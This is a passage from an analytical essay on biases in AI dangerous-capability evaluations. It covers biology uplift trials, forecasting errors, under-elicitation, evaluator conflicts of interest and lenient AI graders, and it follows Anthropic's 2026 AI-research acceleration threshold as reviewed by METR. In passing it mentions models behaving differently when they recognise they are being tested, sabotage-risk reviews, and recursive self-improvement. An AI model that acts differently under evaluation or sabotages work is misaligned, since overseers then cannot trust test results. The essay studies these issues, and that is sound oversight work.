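| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
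|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated novices. They predicted that more than four times as many people would succeed without a model as actually did. Experts may forget how hard their routine work is for a beginner. The virologists expected models to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. A company that relied on virologists would therefore overestimate what novices can do with a model much more than it would overestimate how much the model helps them.

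The trial gives strong evidence against the forecast success rates but weak evidence against the forecast uplift. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, far below the forecast 27%. The overall forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.25, which is within Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

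Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. Their pooled estimate is a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That is well below the fourfold gain in accuracy on written problems, although accuracy and success at a laboratory task aren't quite the same measure.

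Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

A laboratory trial can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, as one of the researchers behind this trial explains in an account published by METR (2026). Participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for analysis. A determined attacker would have more time, and other people might build better tools on top of the model. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have changed much. The researcher concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate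 or underestimate the real effect.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) criticises Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's own uplift studies for small samples and missing control groups. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a company that treats "no significant difference" as proof of safety will tend to underestimate danger. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter.

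### Forecasts of what models will be able to do

Companies also need to predict abilities that models don't have yet, because safeguards can take months to build. Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022 with what happened. On four questions about AI's results on mathematics and language tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

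The four questions are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, and closer to one, because faster progress in AI would raise the results on all of them. But the forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured.

Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than experts did, but predicted the result of the biology trial more accurately. A habit of expecting little change would explain both results. If so, their success in the biology trial is a poor reason to trust their predictions about the next generation of models.

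Participants made a larger error in an earlier survey on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most of the 68 participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The median expert in that survey also thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Yet the forecasters in the later survey that Parry and colleagues describe put the risk at only 0.3%, although o3 had already reached the level in question. The participants and the definition of an epidemic differed slightly, so the comparison is rough. But either the first group overestimated how much the ability matters or the second group failed to take it into account. We can't tell which from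 the data, because such epidemics are too rare to check a forecast of 0.3% against one of 1.5%.

A more recent forecast of AI progress also looks too low, based on a comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR measures the length of software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that the best model can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the institute opened a survey on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four fifths of the expected rise had appeared within 18 days.

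But forecasters don't always underestimate AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. If a company had raised every forecast for 2025 to correct for the errors of 2022, it would have expected too much progress on benchmarks.

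### Tests that find less than the model can do

OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that no test can set an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough.

Their main example is a test of whether models can exploit a common type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5% of cases. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, known as scaffolding, it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them after several attempts. The rise from 5% to 71% multiplies the odds of success by more than 45, far more than the threefold bias in the earlier examples.

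Barnett and Thiergart chose this 2024 example because the jump was so dramatic. They also suggest that future models may depend less on scaffolding, so the gap could shrink. Still, there is a newer sign of poor elicitation in Zhang's study, where models working alone often did better than novices using the same models. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes any result less certain.

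Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the idea of a lower bound into a formal model. They put all dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous an AI system is. Let d be the system's true level and d₀ the level of the threshold. The function r(u) describes how well the tests cover level u, so it is high where there are many sensitive tests. If the system is over the threshold, the probability that the tests miss the crossing is

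exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from d₀ to d.

A miss is less likely the further the system is past the threshold and the better the tests cover the levels in between. If r is 2 at every level, the tests underestimate the system by half a unit on average and have a 14% chance of missing a system one unit over the threshold. If r is instead 0.5, the average underestimate is two units and the chance of missing that system is 61%.

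Bova and colleagues warn that the bias will grow as AI improves unless the tests improve too. Suppose r is 2 up to level 5, where evaluators have plenty of experience, and 0.5 above it. The same tests would then underestimate a system at level 5 by 0.5 units on average and a system at level 7 by 1.4 units. If there were no tests above level 5, every system above it would appear to be at level 5 or lower.

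Bova and colleagues assume in their model, without showing it, that a system always fails tests for dangers above its true level, so test errors can only understate the danger. Real tests may violate this assumption, because evaluators can't ask a model to help build an actual weapon and have to use easier substitutes. In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but models of that generation gave novices little or no measurable help in completing laboratory tasks. A score on such questions is a lower bound on how well a model can answer them, but it can overstate how much the model helps an attacker.

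### Evaluators with a stake in the answer

Many evaluators work for the company whose model they are judging, or otherwise depend on it. The independent evaluator METR has assessed risks with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free usage. In 2025 it published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude might sabotage people's work. METR admitted that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

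METR depends on developers but has still disagreed with them in public. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's latest risk report did not adequately support the report's finding about AI research (METR, 2026). But a few published reviews can't show whether evaluators with ties to developers are biased on average. To measure that, someone would have to compare their judgments with those of independent evaluators on models whose true abilities are known.

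Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their emissions. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The experiment can't separate the effect of the new payment method from the effect of the repeated measurements.

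Medical research shows a smaller effect in the same direction. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review of drug and device studies, found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference.

By analogy, evaluators who depend on a developer will probably underestimate a model's danger when finding it dangerous would delay its release. The analogy is imperfect because an AI company benefits from looking capable, while a factory gains nothing from appearing to pollute. Its staff may have reason to exaggerate how much a model speeds up their work and to play down how much it would help an attacker.

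### AI graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, and these graders are biased too. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain and colleagues tested language models as judges of feedback on students' computer programs. The judges accepted 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

An error of this size could make a test score meaningless. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. A grader like these would accept about 38 of the right answers and at least 45 of the 60 wrong ones, so the model would score 83% or more instead of 40%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this would lead a company to greatly overestimate the danger. But if the company used an equally lenient grader to check whether safeguards had blocked harmful requests, the grader would count many failures as successes, and the company would underestimate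 the danger. So even a company that knows its grader is lenient has to work out whether that leniency overstates or understates the danger in each test.

### Biases that oppose each other

A finding about biological weapons may combine several of these judgments, and their errors can partly cancel out. Suppose poor elicitation cuts an evaluator's odds of danger to a third of what they should be, but she also trusts written tests too much, which doubles her odds. They end up at two thirds of the correct value. If her trust in written tests quadrupled her odds instead, they would end up a third too high. When errors point in opposite directions, we need to know their sizes to tell which way the final judgment leans.

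The direction of error can also change over time, as it may have for estimates of how much AI helps programmers. A company that measured its staff's overconfidence in early 2025 and lowered all later estimates by the same amount could now be underestimating its models.

A company can allow for this by assuming a maximum bias in each direction. In the earlier example, the evaluator's odds were between a third of the correct odds and the correct odds, and minimax regret gave a cutoff of 5.4%. If her odds could also be up to twice the correct odds, the cutoff rises only to 6.3%. This possibility makes little difference here because the company has limited how large the bias can be in that direction.

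| Measure | Direction | Size | Strength of evidence | Has the direction been stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' estimates of their own speedup from AI | Too high | Felt 20% faster, were 19% slower | Good for early 2025, but only 16 people | Unknown since 2025 |
| Speedup in METR's second trial | Probably too low | Unknown | Moderate; participants admitted holding back tasks | No sign of it in the first trial |
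| Forecasts of novices' laboratory success with AI | Too high | 27% forecast, 5.2% actual | Good for the success rate, weak for uplift | Only one trial |
| Written biology tests as a guide to laboratory uplift | Probably too high | About 4-fold against about 1.4-fold | Moderate; the tasks differed | Unknown for newer models |
| Forecasts of AI progress | Mostly too low | Experts gave actual outcomes 25% on average, superforecasters 10% | Moderate; the questions overlap | Mostly, but about right on benchmarks in 2025 |
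| Quick tests compared with full elicitation | Too low | From 5% to 71% or more in an extreme case | Strong for the direction, weak for the size | Yes, for the task tested |
| Evaluators who depend on the developer | Probably too low on danger | No figure for AI | Strong for pollution audits, indirect for AI | Unknown |
| AI graders | Too lenient | Accepted over 75% of invalid answers | One study of programming feedback | Effect on the danger estimate depends on the question |

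## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026, step by step

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could take over AI research or make it much faster. The company fears recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which each model helps build a more capable successor and every other danger in its policy arrives sooner. Anthropic ruled on this threshold at least four times between February and November 2026, and METR reviewed two of the rulings with access to unpublished evidence. We can therefore examine which way each judgment may have been biased and what a different rule would have decided.

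### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic published its first periodic risk assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February. It covered Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. At that point, a model crossed the threshold if it could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was far from full automation and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

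Anthropic's tests gave this conclusion little support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of AI research problems. A second set used scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects. The set's designer had chosen 0.6 as the score below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in this.

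Anthropic was left with a survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools built around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought this more likely than not. They said the model couldn't manage a vaguely defined task for a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to replace one entry-level researcher could not automate a whole research department.

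Under a rule tied to the test score, the first step of this argument would have failed, because 0.613 is above 0.6. The rule would not have put Opus 4.6 over the threshold, which is much higher than the level of a junior researcher. But Anthropic would have needed another reason to think the model was far below the threshold.

### METR's objections to the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, criticised how Anthropic ran the survey and what it concluded from the answers. The lowest probability staff could choose was "under 50%", so sixteen people who put the chance at 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

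Suppose Anthropic wanted to act at a 10% chance of danger, as in the earlier examples. An answer that could mean anything from 0% to 50% has a midpoint of 25%, so under minimax regret the company would have had to treat the model as dangerous. This calculation is too harsh on Anthropic. Replacing a junior researcher is easier than crossing the threshold, so the chance that the model had crossed it was lower than the chance the staff were estimating. The survey doesn't show how much lower.

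METR also objected to the way Anthropic checked the answers. Five of the 16 people did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic sent direct messages to those five, and four then moved to "under 50%". Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The fifth person never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a "no". In its original review, METR called the miscount a significant problem and expected Anthropic to correct it.

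Anthropic followed up only on the answers that pointed to danger. Checking whether people misread a question is reasonable, but checking only those answers can bias the result. Suppose four of the 16 people misread it, two making the model look more capable than it is and two making it look less capable. Following up only on the high answers corrects the first two mistakes and leaves the other two, so the result underestimates the model. People may also feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. METR read summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure and classed the issue as minor.

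The survey's wording could have pushed answers the same way. Its title named the next safety level, and Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

These features all tend to make a model look less capable. The staff may have erred in the other direction, since METR's trial had found that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. METR cited that trial as a reason to doubt that the staff were calibrated, but did not estimate the combined effect.

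METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

Much of the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist in February. A rule that required sufficient evidence at the time of the decision would have delayed the "very low" rating until spring, although the rating now looks correct. METR also found a gap in the argument, and better survey questions could not have closed it. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research.

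### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition is the one that has mattered since.

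For an acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, rather than from hiring more people or buying more computing power. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

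In the policy's example of doubling, a company in a normal year uses 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a 9-fold increase in computing power. At double the rate, the company would make two years of progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Doubling researchers' productivity would have a smaller effect. If it doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient in a year, but computing power would still grow only 3-fold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress. Algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast as normal to reach 81-fold without faster growth in computing power. These estimates also assume that twice as much research gives twice as much progress, which Anthropic warns might not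 be true.

Staff estimates taken at face value would have triggered a productivity threshold in February, months before anyone claimed that progress itself had doubled. The 16 staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. They probably overestimated the gain, as the programmers had, so a company that used their figures uncorrected would have raised a false alarm.

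Some parts of the new definition make a crossing easier to declare. "Expect" allows Anthropic to act before the acceleration has happened, and "plausible" means it doesn't have to prove that AI is the cause. The baseline makes a crossing harder to declare, because progress has to reach twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has ever sustained without such help.

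Picking the fastest past rate causes the same selection error as picking the highest of several estimates. Suppose Anthropic had measured progress over three earlier periods with the same true rate, and each measurement had a typical random error of 15%. The fastest of the three measurements would be about 13% too high on average, so progress would have to be about 2.25 times as fast as before to look like a doubling. Anthropic limits this error by requiring each period to cover at least three generations of models.

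The July revision also settled a case that staff had been arguing about. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to the old pace. AI has doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, reasoning that the two effects could keep cancelling out without runaway acceleration. A rule based only on AI's contribution would count it. That rule would give an earlier warning if the other causes of the slowdown later went away, but more false alarms if they didn't. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

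### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 14 August and assessed the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a stronger model used internally, called Model 2. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and that the threshold had not been met.

Anthropic was less confident than in February, because its best task-based tests could no longer measure improvements and it saw early signs of acceleration. One internal test, a set of real research tasks from inside the company, still left some room for improvement. Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time and Anthropic's researchers 85%, according to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report. That gap is evidence that Model 2 could not fully replace the researchers, but it is weak evidence about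 acceleration, since a model can speed up research a great deal while failing more often than a person.

Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version gave readers a firmer impression.

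In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Still, Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

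The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would mean almost a 50% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic had reasons to think the chance was lower, but it could hardly call a doubling plausible and consider the chance negligible.

A company that decides by its central estimate is in effect using a 50% cutoff, which is right only if a missed crossing is no worse than a false alarm. With the 10% cutoff from the earlier examples, a 20% or 30% chance that the threshold had been crossed would have been enough to act on in August. OpenAI had acted on only a possibility a week earlier, in the case of Astra.

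Anthropic's second argument was that the threshold is meant to detect automation, and the company was fairly confident that its acceleration in 2025 had come mostly from causes other than AI. But it also believed that AI had been "a key factor" in keeping up the faster pace until July. The definition requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so this argument was weaker than it would have been under a rule that required proof.

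A false alarm in August might have had only minor consequences, which is another reason for a low cutoff. When a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report with important redactions. It must also delay development if it has strong evidence either that no competitor will soon have such a model or that all its competitors can show they have contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it cannot promise more on its own, because if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

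The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took a fairly favourable view of the August report overall. He had been sceptical of such reports but found this one disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself. In praising it, he assumed that the company was not leaving out the worst. The private version of the report was more alarming than the public one on the acceleration figure, and outsiders learned this only because METR had read both.

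### METR measures the acceleration

METR published its own estimate on the same day as its November review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they had interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. METR studied Anthropic's records and did not test the unreleased models itself.

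The main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
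| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

If we treat the 95% interval in the main analysis as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 40% chance that progress had at least doubled. That figure reflects only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, change the result more. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so a company could choose a defensible method that puts it well under the threshold or well over it. A rule that fixed the method in advance would remove this freedom, though it could also lock in a bad method.

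Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. The policy protects against this by requiring the use of the fastest earlier rate.

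Evidence from released models alone gives too low an estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. The documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave an earlier estimate of about 1.7 times, which rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models.

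METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation, but one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. That would meet Anthropic's definition, which requires only a substantial contribution from AI, but not a rule that required AI to double the rate by itself.

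Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight. People voted with emoji, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

But a real 12-fold gain in personal speed could still fit METR's estimate. In the policy's example, half of normal progress comes from computing power and half from algorithms. If algorithmic progress rose only with the square root of research speed, a 12-fold gain would make algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. If it rose with the cube root, overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast. Even with a perfectly accurate poll, no one could tell which side of the threshold Anthropic was on without also knowing how much extra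 progress extra research brings.

Outside experts may have leaned the other way, toward underestimating the speedup. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Mowshowitz was surprised that they were surprised. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks people inside the companies had been warning for some time that progress was speeding up, and that anyone who changed their mind because of METR's report had been wrong to discount those warnings. But the insiders' testimony also included the claim of a 12-fold speedup, so outsiders had some reason to discount it.

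Readers can't settle these disagreements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations, and says that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up, which would add to the danger the threshold is meant to address. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

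METR did not endorse the company's reasoning and thought readers now had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He also thought Congress should demand the full version.

People at METR read the same report but differed on how to apply the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She was judging the situation in October, while METR's more cautious review concerned July.

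### Two answers in two days

On 9 November, Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Zinner reports that the company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and thought the model was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. It made that judgment on 23 September, before finishing its study of Anthropic's internal data.

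Such tests are a poor guide to the second part of the definition, which concerns how fast a whole company progresses. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, using five kinds of task over ten working days of access to the model. METR stated that it was not checking compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

On 10 November, a day after the Mythos 5.2 documentation, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in an amended prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic based the finding "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because the documentation is about a single model, while the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

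Anthropic had revised the same passage twice in about two weeks. In the original prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had crossed the threshold and removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding that threshold.

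Anthropic's admission of 2 November is rare direct evidence of the direction of its errors. The company had recognised an acceleration too late, and it said that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", which is a reason to expect the same error again. A benchmark score measures a finished model, so by the time a series of scores shows a faster trend, the research behind it is months old. Unless evaluators allow for this delay, they will underestimate the current pace whenever progress is speeding up.

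If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, which METR finds plausible, Anthropic declared it at least 118 days late, on 10 November. At double the old pace, the company would have made nearly eight months of normal progress in that time. If its rule had covered only observed crossings, it would have waited longer, because even then it did not claim to have observed one.

The policy already included the word "expect" in July, so the same rule could have led to the same finding in August. Anthropic then had an indicator at 1.97 and saw early signs of acceleration, and a small further rise would have been enough. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic expected one. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish, and the prospectus doesn't say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

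A finding based on expectations can be wrong in either direction. Most experts have underestimated AI progress, which would make such a finding come too late. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors may like the idea that its research is accelerating, which could make the finding come too early. Investors can also sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so it has a legal reason to mention a likely crossing there, while a finding in a safety report mainly brings new obligations. None of this proves that the finding was biased, and METR's estimate of a rough doubling supports the finding.

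Two days after the prospectus, Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold crossing in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, the company wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that it would publish more.

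## Eliciting and recalibrating the judgment

Anthropic couldn't tell how far to trust the sixteen staff it surveyed in February, because it had no record of how their earlier judgments compared with known answers. Scientists who advise on nuclear accidents and volcanoes have worked on this problem for decades. They question experts using a fixed procedure, called expert elicitation, and some also test the experts on questions with checkable answers. A company could do the same with its evaluators before comparing their judgment with a threshold. A good procedure removes some errors, and the test questions measure those that remain.

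### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model, in the Netherlands in the late 1980s. The analyst first collects seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field that the analyst can answer, or soon will be able to, but the experts can't. In an American study of food poisoning, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

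For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below her low value, 45% between her low and middle values, 45% between her middle and high values, and 5% above her high value.

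The calibration score measures how far the results depart from these proportions. If there are M seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the shares diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Higher scores are better, and analysts often treat a score below 0.05 as poor. The first two rows below come from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), and the last two apply the same formula to invented experts.

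| True answers below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The third and fourth experts get the same score, even though the third's middle value was too low on nine of the ten questions and the fourth's was too high on nine. A company that wants to know whether its evaluators tend to estimate too high or too low has to look at these counts as well as the score.

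An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the classical model also has an information score, which compares her distribution with one that spreads probability evenly over the whole plausible range. For a quantity between 0 and 100, estimates of 40, 50 and 60 get an information score of 1.14, while estimates of 30, 50 and 70 get 0.55.

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score to get their weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.01 and information scores of 0.55, 1.14 and 1.14. The products are 0.46, 0.44 and 0.01, so the first two get about half the weight each and the third gets 1%, or nothing if the cutoff is 0.05. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions on the question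 that matters.

### How performance weights compare with equal weights

Experts are often poorly calibrated on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that about three quarters of 530 experts in 49 studies had calibration scores below 0.05. This is a good reason to test evaluators, whatever the company does with the results.

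It is harder to establish whether the weights help, because researchers usually don't learn the answers to the questions that matter. They therefore split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 26 of the studies. Cooke and his co-authors later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

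Performance weights won by giving narrower ranges. Their calibration was slightly worse than that of equal weights, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54. Both scores are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, but the tests are weak because a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for checking. A narrow range is useful for a threshold decision only if it contains the truth, so the case for performance weights is weaker here than 42 wins out of 49 suggests. Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a company with few seed questions.

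Earlier tests gave mixed results, partly because of how researchers ran them. Some researchers removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Colson and Cooke show why this is unfair using a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight on the full record. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other. The weighted average then gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%.

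Some experts really are better than others at judging uncertainty, at least on the kinds of question in the test. To test whether the differences in their scores were only luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have put it there in about two or three.

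### The IDEA protocol

Experts usually answer alone in the classical model. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets them learn from one another but tries to prevent loud or senior people from dominating. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and her confidence that the truth lies in the range. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses why they differ. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers combine these by a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

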